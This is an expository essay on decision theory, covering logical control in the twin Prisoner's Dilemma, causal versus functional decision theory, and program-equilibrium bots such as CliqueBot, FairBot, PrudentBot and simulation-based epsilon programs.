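Soares thinks of a person as a long calculation with a short one inside it. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331, and you bet on the result. Later, someone else uses another calculator to check whether 1,331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused your bet. Soares also imagines Omicron, a weaker predictor than Omega, who has examined the short calculation but knows nothing else about you. Omicron can foresee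 whether you will take one box, but not what you would draw on a whiteboard.

This objection matters little for a program that only chooses a move, because the program has no other part that could be credited with the choice. It matters more for people, though Soares grants that someone still torn between decision theories puts much more of themselves into the choice, and that for such a person "you" and "your algorithm" are nearly synonyms.

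### Does each twin control the other?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the copy is a deterministic machine, so its own state fully explains what it does, without reference to you. The commenter added that the situation is symmetrical, which suggests correlation rather than control. Control normally runs one way, as from puppeteer to puppet. Carlsmith first says that the copy is your puppet, then that you are equally the copy's puppet, and finally that neither of you is a puppet.

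Someone replied that your own state also fully explains what your hand does, yet you control your hand. The asymmetry is between the decision process and the hand. The same decision process occurs in both rooms, and it relates to the copy's hand in the same way as to yours.

This seems the best answer, but it makes "each twin controls the other" a misleading description. That phrase suggests that one twin could push towards cooperation while the other pushes towards defection. Exact copies can't disagree in this way, because they are making a single decision in two places.

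Nesov, also commenting on the essay, preferred to identify the agent with the algorithm and to treat the copies as places where it runs. One reason is that an algorithm's output can determine which copies exist. In his example, five distant rooms are numbered on the outside, and the copy in each occupied room writes a whole number on a board. A room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of the number the copies write. If the algorithm's answer is 7, all five rooms are empty, so it would be strange to describe this as one copy controlling the others.

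Soares made a similar point with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. If he and Carlsmith played it, both would recognize the game, do the same short calculation and go for the stag. Soares would say that the calculation controls both of them and that neither controls the other. Carlsmith replied that he could still feel some control over a player who predicts him well, but that they would soon be arguing about terminology.

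Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about more than words, because Soares's description shows a limit on Carlsmith's control that Carlsmith's own description obscures. Carlsmith can determine whether Soares hunts the stag, but not anything else Soares does. Suppose they both have to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures are identical. They will probably miss the bonus, because the calculation they share doesn't cover what to draw.

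Drescher questioned the wording in 2009, when Yudkowsky first used the phrase "logical control". Drescher preferred to say that we "choose" the output, or have a choice about it, because "control" sounds too much like "cause". He compared this to the way most materialists give up the word "soul" but keep "consciousness". Yudkowsky thought "choose" was worse because it suggests that several outcomes are really possible, while "control" fits better with determinism. Drescher answered that the alternatives are only things the agent supposes while deliberating, which is compatible with determinism. He called the disagreement purely terminological.

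He was right that the four steps work with either word. An agent can settle a fact by deciding, even if the decision doesn't cause the fact and the relation between them isn't one-way. But "control" makes the third step sound like power over another agent, which twins don't have over each other. The symmetry is harder to explain away when the players are different programs that reason about each other. Each program then deliberates separately and may treat the other's result as following from its own.

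### Why a causal theorist still defects

A causal theorist can accept every step of the argument except the last. They can say that your decision may in some sense settle your twin's move but doesn't cause it, and that a rational agent should care about what it causes.

To illustrate this for Newcomb's problem, Carlsmith borrows an example from Drescher's book. The example also works for twins. Suppose a friend can already see what the other player has done, and you ask which choice will leave you richer. You know before your friend answers that they will tell you to take the thousand, whatever they see.

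Carlsmith replies that causal decision theory uses figures that nobody should believe. Suppose you are 99% sure that your copy will defect. The causal agent holds that probability fixed, so cooperating is worth 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, and defecting is worth $11,000. But you know that the copy does whatever you do. If you cooperate, you should expect $1 million, so $10,000 is "just … not the right number". A causal theorist will say that the figure measures what the act would contribute and was never meant as a forecast, and that those who cooperate with a twin were going to get their million anyway.

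Soares thinks both sides reject dominated options but disagree about which outcomes belong in the table. The causal theorist includes the outcome in which you defect and your twin cooperates, and the logical theorist leaves it out because it can't happen. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that the twins run a deterministic program, so one of the two matching outcomes, mutual cooperation or mutual defection, is also impossible. If impossibility were enough to remove an outcome, only one would remain and there would be nothing to choose. The logical theorist therefore has to exclude the mixed outcomes, which the agent can already rule out, but keep both matching outcomes, because the agent doesn't yet know which of them is impossible.

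That is a principled line, but a causal theorist needn't accept it. Soares says that a critic may fairly call his suppositions about what would happen "flat-out metaphysically wrong". Carlsmith doesn't always claim to refute the causal theorist either. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money until it feels as if you can decide what the box contains. But he admits that, on the causal reading of "would", you would have got $1,000 more on every round by taking both boxes, and that he has no especially deep response.

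Some people hope to reach the cooperative answer while keeping causal decision theory, by appealing to your uncertainty about who you are. If Omega predicts you by simulating you, you might be the simulation, in which case taking one box causes Omega to fill it. Carlsmith considers a case where you think you are equally likely to be real or simulated, you care only about what the real you gets, and you are 99% confident that each version takes one box. For a causal agent, the expected value is then $995,005 for taking one box and $495,505 for taking both.

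If each version cares only about itself, the advantage disappears. A simulation that Omega is about to switch off gains nothing from either choice, and the real chooser prefers to take both boxes. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma is a game between selfish players, so not knowing which twin you are gives you no causal reason to cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious chooser knows it isn't the simulation. Predictors may also be able to predict a choice without running a simulation.

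MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, offers the causal theorist another compromise, which is to use causal decision theory to assess what sort of person to be as well as which act to perform. Defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be someone who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what you are like or because you will play again. This explains much of the appeal of cooperation in ordinary life. It doesn't help in Carlsmith's case, which has one round, no observers and a copy that already exists, so a causal theorist there has to defect and accept $1,000.

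### Similar players and the one winning answer

Most pairs of players are not exact copies, which makes it doubtful that they run the same computation. Carlsmith thinks small differences needn't matter. You and your copy might wear different colored hats, or the copying might introduce a few errors. Your copy might even want to make paperclips while you want to build utopias. He would still count the correlation between your choices, as long as it remained strong.

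Some differences are more worrying, such as a light that comes on in your room to tell you that your copy has already chosen. People who see such a light may think that they can no longer affect the other choice and might as well defect. Your copy saw no light, so what you do after seeing yours may be poor evidence of what it did. Carlsmith concedes that the case for control feels strongest when the copy would match any whim of yours, and weakens when the match holds only for some choices or some incentives.

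*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* considers a person and their brother, a person and an almost exact copy of them, and two successive versions of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It asks whether one member of each pair would have decided differently if the other had. The post argues that this question has no answer, because it asks how one mathematical function would differ if another had an output that it can't have.

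In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Dai debated the case of two programmers who can't see each other's code. The debate was an early test of how similar two players must be for their decisions to be related. One participant argued that both programmers want to do the winning thing, that their situations are symmetrical, and that there is "only one Winning Thing", so if both are good at winning, their decisions must be related.

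Dai answered with a case in which a brain lesion makes one designer choose defection without affecting that designer's skill at building AIs. If all the others have concluded that cooperation wins, the designer with the lesion takes "everyone else's lunch money". The reply was that this designer merely got lucky, and that nobody can follow the example on purpose, because choosing to acquire a lesion is another way of choosing to defect. With the payoffs used here, one such player also gives the rest no reason to stop cooperating. If a fraction *d* of opponents always defect and the rest match your move, cooperating earns 5(1 − *d*) and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more as long as fewer than four in five opponents always defect.

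Dai strengthened the worry by pointing out that the calculation assumes players want points for their own sake. If they can use their winnings to gather resources or make more AIs like themselves, a single defector might eventually own everything, so cooperating would be safe only if the share of cooperators were close to 100%. Dai doubted it would be anywhere near that high. Dai saw no reason for evolution to produce minds that reason in Yudkowsky's way, and thought somebody would always find defection obvious and resist persuasion.

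Yudkowsky repeated that Dai was predicting all the designers with one argument, and that this was already a case of "guessing the other agent's source code". If we saw mutual cooperation in three dealings between alien civilizations, we would expect it in a fourth, although nothing physical connects them.

This shows that strangers' decisions can be correlated, but not that your decision determines theirs. If every other designer will defect whatever you conclude, you can predict them all with a single argument, but you control none of them. To have control, you must be following the same reasoning as they are, and its conclusion must still be open when you decide. The argument from the one winning answer assumes the first condition and doesn't address the second. Two skilled designers might be bound to make the same choice, but that choice might be to defect.

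Dai later acknowledged that people's intuitions may come from unconscious computations similar to their explicit reasoning. If so, there would be some dependence even between designers who disagree. Dai then asked whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation, which nobody had.

### Is there a fact about which computation a player runs?

MacAskill doubts that the claim of a shared computation has a definite meaning, even for a predictor who simulates you. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is physically the same, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign there marks a positive number, the two calculators run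 the same algorithm in different notation.

MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact decides between these descriptions. On a theory where you should cooperate when the other player runs your algorithm, you should then cooperate under one reading of the symbols and defect under another. He adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, one process can count as running a great many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might match your decision algorithm under some mapping, and you would then have to suppose that if you decided differently, the economy would be different too.

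Yudkowsky faced a version of this challenge in 2009, when a critic asked what stops you from treating the laws of physics as your program, in which case you would seem to control every physical object. He answered that you don't have to decide which computation you "really" are. You can regard a calculator as performing a dozen different calculations at once. If your inferences are sound, every description of it will lead you to compatible conclusions about other calculators.

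That reply deals well with the minus signs. If you learn that the ordinary calculator shows 4, you can infer that the foreign one shows −4, whatever people abroad take the sign to mean. Likewise, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs to know whether the other player will press "cooperate" if it does, because the payoffs depend on which buttons they press. Logical dependence is enough for this, as it was for Dai's program that returned only the first bit of another program's output, so the players needn't run the same algorithm under some official description.

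A defender of functional decision theory similarly suggested that the foreign calculator depends on the ordinary one's function because it computes the sum before adding the sign. Someone asked why the ordinary calculator doesn't equally depend on the foreign one, since it could be working out −4 and dropping the sign. The answer was that dependence has no direction here. That is no problem for an agent that only draws inferences, but an agent that performs surgery needs a graph with arrows, and the choice of arrows affects what it does.

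The economy is a harder case. One response is that you couldn't use such a match. To construct the mapping, somebody would have to record what the economy did and pair the events with the steps of your algorithm afterwards. So you can't foresee anything about the economy by supposing an output for yourself, just as you can't choose a digit of π because Omega tells you that it will match your answer. This response is plausible, but it relies on a distinction between inferences an agent may and may not use, which nobody has stated precisely. Demski, replying to MacAskill, agreed that a satisfactory account of computation shouldn't imply that every process runs every algorithm. He thought that such an account was needed anyway, because whether a creature is suffering may depend on which computations it runs.

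MacAskill's other examples concern players who know very little about you. For example, a predictor may have noticed only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. The predictor runs nothing like your algorithm, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes despite the correlation. We can imagine improving the predictor in small steps, from a crude physical process that responds to the causes of your behavior to a mind that understands you. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny improvement at some point should reverse the right answer.

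Demski didn't see why sudden reversals are a special problem. Any theory that picks the option with the higher expected value will switch when one option's value rises from just below the other's to just above it. This answer works if dependence comes in degrees, as in Dai's scheme, but less well if two players either share a node in a graph or don't.

### Two approximations of one theory

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a later LessWrong post, shows how much can depend on whether two agents share a node. The two agents regard the same ideal decision theory as correct, but neither has the computing power to follow it exactly. Each approximates it with its own shortcuts, so the approximations are different computations. In a graph, the ideal theory's output is one node with an arrow to each agent's approximation, and each approximation has an arrow to that agent's move.

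An agent that performs surgery sets the output of the computation it runs, which is its own approximation of the ideal theory. The surgery cuts the arrow from the ideal theory to that approximation, and no other path connects the agent to the second player. The agent therefore treats the second player's move as fixed and defects. The second player does the same, so each gets a payoff of 1, although both believe in logical control.

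An agent that uses conditional probabilities instead treats its own output as evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what the other approximation will output. If the other player's move matches yours with probability *p*, whichever move you make, then cooperating is worth 5*p* and defecting is worth 6 − 5*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 0.6, which is again Lewis's threshold.

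Suppose that each agent follows the ideal theory's recommendation 90% of the time, with independent errors. Neither knows what the recommendation is, and each thinks both moves are equally likely to be the recommended one. The agents match if both are right or both are wrong, so *p* is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

| How the agent reasons | Other cooperates if you cooperate | Other cooperates if you defect | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
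|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on its own approximation | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Conditions, not knowing the recommendation | 82% | 18% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Conditions, knowing that the recommendation is "cooperate" | 90% | 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Under these assumptions, conditional reasoning supports cooperation if each agent follows the ideal theory more than about 72% of the time. The post concludes that anyone who wants robust cooperation between similar players should prefer conditional probability to intervention.

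The last row shows a weakness in that recommendation. Once an agent knows what the ideal theory recommends, it can learn nothing more about the other player from its own output, because the errors are independent. The common cause screens off one approximation from the other, and the conditional reasoner defects too. The post does say that its argument requires that there be no screening off. But an agent that tries to follow the ideal theory's recommendation will presumably try to find out what it is, and in this example the argument works only if the agent stops before it finds out.

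Defenders of intervention could reply that the two agents happen to use the same approximation, but this is unlikely because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. They could also reply that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. The post objects that the agents would then have to divide simple problems from hard ones in exactly the same way, because it treats a node as the complete table of what a program does in every situation it handles. That seems too strict, because the node in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula is the output for one particular set of beliefs and observations, so two agents could share it while differing elsewhere. They would still need the same beliefs and the same graph, which is a demanding requirement for two agents built separately.

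Each agent could also pretend to be the ideal theory, whose node does lead to both players. But if you expect the other agent to pretend as well, you expect it to cooperate whatever you really do, because it takes you to be an ideal partner. You can then gain a point by defecting. The other agent reasons the same way, so both defect.

A commenter thought the whole argument took the rules for drawing nodes too seriously, since people add logical nodes to a causal graph to get a useful model of what happens when they decide, and can choose whichever nodes serve that purpose. That is reasonable for someone drawing a graph by hand, but it gives an agent no rule for choosing them. Yudkowsky had listed as an open problem whether an agent that only approximates his formula should reason about the formula or about its approximation. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) let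 a twin run only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and as the post points out, they don't explain why that would be enough.

Soares suggested to Carlsmith that imperfect predictors raise no new question, because you can split any such problem into a case where the predictor is accurate and a case where it isn't. He argued that the main theories all agree on how to combine cases, so they must disagree about the case of perfect accuracy. The threshold above fits this description. When the moves match, you get 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. When they don't, you get 0 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. But a causal theorist has good reason to reject the split. If the other player has already chosen to cooperate, your move causes the match or the mismatch. Causal decision theory weighs cases only when the act doesn't affect which case holds, so it won't treat *p* as the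 same for both moves.

### Copies who must choose differently

Two players can fail to get what they both want even if they certainly share a computation. The copies labelled L and R would fail this way if each considered only its own label. Dai's February 2010 version of the problem shows why. Omega numbers the copies 1 and 2, and each copy picks option A or B. Each gets $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

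Dai's original agent picks the best output for the input it has received, which causes a problem here. If you are copy 1, you can't work out what follows from your algorithm returning A on the input "1" without knowing what it would then return on the input "2".

If it returned A on "1", perhaps it would also return A on "2". By symmetry, if it returned B on "1", it would return B on "2", so both options earn nothing. Or perhaps it would return the opposite option on "2". Then both options earn $10, so you have no reason to prefer either and might as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so you both get nothing. Neither assumption leads to the right result.

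Dai's remedy was to set the input aside and compare whole policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on "1", B on "2" | A | B | $10 |
| B on "1", A on "2" | B | A | $10 |

Two policies earn $10, and the copies break the tie the same way because they run the same program. *UDT1.01*, a later account of Dai's theory, describes the original version as acting as if its choice were independent of its other selves' decisions, instead of coordinating with them.

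Some readers thought the original agent could succeed without the remedy, because the numbers 1 and 2 are different inputs and so the symmetry argument may not apply. One reader specified a mathematical intuition for the agent that links A on "1" with success and A on "2" with failure. An agent with this intuition picks A as copy 1 and B as copy 2, and both copies are paid. Someone else called this cheating, because whoever wrote the intuition had already chosen the policy. The example proves that some agents of the original kind succeed, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent would acquire the right intuition without first comparing policies.

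Choosing policies also depends on how the players break ties. If they have different source code, they may not represent their labels the same way. A commenter asked what would happen if Omega labelled one player with a spade and the other with a club. A player who sorts labels alphabetically puts clubs first, while a bridge player puts spades first. If each player's policy assigns option A to the label it puts first, an alphabetical player with the club and a bridge player with the spade both pick A and get nothing, even though both chose sensible policies and wanted the same result.

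Dai concluded that if reasoning about logical correlations can't always secure a good outcome for copies with identical goals, it probably can't produce a fair one for strangers with different goals. He suggested that it might be necessary to first specify a fair way to merge different preferences, and then work out how to get agents to join in.

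## How two different programs can secure each other's cooperation

Wei Dai's 2009 theory lets an agent determine the move of another program that it can prove equivalent to its own. It leaves open how two decisions could depend on each other when the players have different source code and can only predict each other. Suppose each player will cooperate if and only if it predicts that the other will. The left player then has to predict the right player's prediction of the left player's move, which depends on a further prediction, and so on. Requiring the predictions to be accurate doesn't determine what the players do either, because they would be accurate whether both players cooperated or both defected.

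Researchers have since found programs that avoid this circularity and cooperate. Some look for proofs about each other, and others simulate each other.

### Programs that recognize their own text

In the program game version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program instead of a move. Program A receives program B's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and B does the same with A's. *Loebian cooperation version 2* treats the outputs A(B) and B(A) as moves in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

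Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but there is a better one. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004:

```
def clique_bot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_own_source_code:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If both players submit this program, both get 5. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with members of its own clique.

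CliqueBot compares text, so an extra space in one player's file makes both programs defect, and each player gets 1. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies program games, gave Filan another example. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programmers had the same idea, but their programs defect against each other. CliqueBot therefore works only for players who agree on the exact text beforehand. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only the ones the programmer had thought of.

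Looser checks of the text are no safer. Oesterheld recalled a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation, including unfair ones. With the payoffs used here, they can support any pair of payoffs that two players could produce by randomizing independently, provided that each gets at least the 1 point it can guarantee by defecting. In an example that Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which here would earn them 3 and 5.4. The player who gets 3 can't do better by changing its program, because the other program always defects unless it sees the agreed text.

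### Cooperation by proof

A program can avoid comparing text if it reasons about what its opponent will do. The best-known example is FairBot:

```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    search for a proof that
        opponent(fair_bot) == "cooperate"
    if there is one: return "cooperate"
    otherwise: return "defect"
```

Barasz and colleagues developed the idea from an unpublished draft by Slepnev. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof of cooperation. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but most people expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. All of them either gave the wrong answer or supported the right one with an invalid argument, such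 as that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them.

*AI cooperation in practice* describes a program that searches for a proof that it returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 if it doesn't. The program returns 1, although both outputs look consistent. It can be proved from the code that if "the program returns 1" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the program finds a proof.

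Two FairBots that different people wrote in different languages cooperate for the same reason. Call them Left and Right. Let A be the statement "Left cooperates with Right" and B the statement "Right cooperates with Left". As before, □ means "it is provable that". Peano arithmetic can then prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A. Left's code makes it cooperate if Right's cooperation is provable.
2. □A → B. Right's code makes it cooperate if Left's cooperation is provable.
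3. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate can serve as a proof that each one does.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 4 and 3.
6. A and B. Löb's theorem gives this from line 5.

Since line 6 is provable, Left's search finds a proof that Right cooperates, Right's search finds a proof that Left cooperates, and both cooperate.

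The derivation works if Left and Right can both prove everything that follows from some shared set of axioms, and if its six lines can be derived from that set. The two programs needn't be equivalent, have similar code, or use the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot whose axioms include "Peano arithmetic is consistent" will cooperate with one whose axioms include "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

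As long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, it also never cooperates with an opponent that defects. No opponent can therefore get more than 5 against it, and since another FairBot gets 5, a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium.

The derivation works because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Swapping the two moves gives a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same six lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two of these programs both defect. Löb's theorem applies regardless of which outcome is better for the players, and FairBot's programmer took that into account by making cooperation the move that needs a proof.

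### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gets 5 when it could have got 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, though it may look like decency. In their example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, but you know that it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Repaying the virus by cooperating would mean infecting your friends, which nobody thinks you should do.

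Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption for opponents like FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming consistency. Without this assumption, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with itself.

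The table shows how the programs do against each other, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **PrudentBot** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

PrudentBot has to check what its opponent does against a third program in order to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this logical type considers only what its opponent does against it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. It can prove that either opponent cooperates with it, and it has no other information to tell them apart.

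PrudentBot tests how its opponent acts toward DefectBot, in place of testing what the opponent would do if PrudentBot itself defected. This avoids logical counterfactuals because DefectBot is a different program that really does defect.

The substitute can still give the wrong answer. One example is an opponent that cooperates if the code it receives is PrudentBot's and defects otherwise. It passes both tests, because it cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. But this opponent's move depends only on the text of PrudentBot's code, not on the decision the code returns, and the tests don't detect the difference.

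PrudentBot isn't always better than FairBot, either. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that an opponent who knows about program games might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If each is equally likely, PrudentBot gets 6 against the first and 1 against the second, an average of 3.5, while FairBot gets 5 against both.

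### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described so far isn't a real program, because its search never ends if no proof exists. A real FairBot has to stop after checking all proofs up to some length of *k* characters, and defect if it has found none. It isn't obvious that two such programs still cooperate, because Löb's theorem uses the fact that if a statement is provable, the system can also prove that it is provable, and this second proof may be longer than the first. If *k* is very small, neither program can prove anything, and both defect.

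*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose f(*k*) grows fast enough, and the system can prove, for every *k*, that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*) is true. Then the system can prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

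How fast f(*k*) must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to verify that the proof exists. Critch expects the length to grow only by a constant factor in a well-designed system. In that case, f(*k*) only has to outgrow log *k*. This is because writing down the number *k* takes about log *k* digits, so a proof about FairBots with an enormous limit can be fairly short. FairBot's limit is *k*, which grows much faster than log *k*, so two FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough.

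The result also covers two different programs. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both limits are above some threshold. The limits needn't match, so one program might stop at a million characters and the other at a billion.

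This makes FairBot a program that a computer could in principle run, which the original result didn't. But the theorem doesn't give the threshold for any particular pair of programs, and checking every proof in order is impractical at the lengths Slepnev thought necessary, so a practical FairBot would need a much better way to find proofs.

### Cooperation by simulation

Even a good theorem prover may be unable to show what a complicated opponent will do, especially if the opponent is a large neural network. It is often easier to run the opponent and see, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small random chance of stopping, written ε:

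```
def epsilon_bot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return "cooperate"
    otherwise: return opponent(epsilon_bot)
```

When two of these programs meet, the left one usually simulates the right one, which usually simulates the left one again, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating the other, which ends the chain. The chance that the chain reaches *n* simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the process ends with probability 1. The expected number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01.

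The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it simulated, up to the move played in the actual game. The two programs therefore always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

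To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose your program cooperates with the ε program with probability *x*. The ε program then cooperates with you with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. With the payoffs used here, you start with 1 point, gain 5 if the other player cooperates and lose 1 if you cooperate yourself. Your expected payoff is therefore

1 + 5(ε + (1 − ε)*x*) − *x* = 1 + 5ε + (4 − 5ε)*x*

Your average payoff increases with *x* if ε is less than 4/5, so you do best by cooperating every time, which gets you 5. If ε is 0.1 and you always defect, you get 1.5 on average and the ε program gets 0.9. A smaller ε reduces the ε program's loss but makes the simulations take longer.

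The ε program also handles a slightly unreliable opponent better than FairBot does. If the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, FairBot can't prove that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects. With ε at 0.1, the ε program cooperates with the same opponent 95.5% of the time. But like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Programmers who choose different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot and the ε program cooperate with each other. If the ε program's cooperation is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε program, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. The ε program therefore cooperates if its cooperation is provable. By Löb's theorem, it follows that its cooperation is provable, so both programs cooperate.

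PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε program. The original PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that defect against DefectBot, and the ε program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. The changed version accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with high enough probability. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

### Which outcomes simulation can reach

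The ε program was built for two players. If three players each simulate both of the others, new simulations start faster than old ones end. With ε at 0.1, the chance that the process ever stops is at most one in nine. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fixed this with a program that uses a sequence of random numbers to set in advance how deep its simulations will go. It gives each simulated program a shortened version of the sequence, so that the simulated program stops sooner. This lets the program simulate and respond to a whole history of play, whereas the ε program responds to only one earlier move.

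The outcomes these programs can support depend on whether they all read the same random numbers. If they do, they can support any outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could limit it to by punishing it, including outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices.

If each program has its own random numbers, this is no longer true for every game. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two pirates do so, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Lawyers therefore deter a defector only if the other two pirates both hire one. Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs run separate simulations with their own random numbers, so often only one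 of them sees a defection and hires a lawyer, which has no effect on a defector. Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from full cooperation. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that learns about its opponents only by simulating them can sustain full cooperation in this game, unless it punishes opponents by refusing to halt.

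This limit doesn't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two moves. Cooper and colleagues proved that private random numbers are enough for games of this kind. The programs can support any payoffs that the players could produce by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets more than 1.

The number of simulations can also affect whether player 2 cooperates. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep the $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program returns $4 with probability *f*, player 2 expects *f*(6 − 4*f*) dollars. This is highest, at $2.25, when *f* is 3/4, so player 2 keeps all $6 in a quarter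 of the cases where it receives the money. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return $4, player 2 expects *f*²(6 − 4*f*) dollars. This is highest when *f* is 1, so player 2 always returns $4 and keeps $2.

### Is this logical control?

A causal decision theorist can submit FairBot without accepting anything Yudkowsky or Dai proposed. The opposing program reads the code you submit, so your choice of code physically affects what that program does. If you expect the other player to submit FairBot, submitting FairBot causes you to get 5 instead of the 1 you would get by submitting DefectBot.

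A causal theorist can raise the usual objection once the programs are running. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, about to print their answers at the same time. Neither printout can affect the other, so it seems that one program would do better to print "defect" while the other prints "cooperate". Critch replies that no program could ever get this result against FairBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate. That is correct, and it is a good reason to submit a program that cooperates, but it doesn't show that a running FairBot determines the other program's move by deciding.

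FairBot doesn't decide in the required sense, because its code contains no payoffs and never compares what would follow from cooperating and from defecting. Filan remarks that CliqueBot computes no expected utility and just follows a fixed rule, and the same is true of FairBot. FairBot also fails Nesov's stricter condition for control, because the other player's dependence on it doesn't guide what it does. It cooperates with another FairBot, whose move depends on its own, but it also cooperates with CooperateBot, whose move depends on nothing. PrudentBot comes closer, because it tests whether its opponent treats a defector differently.

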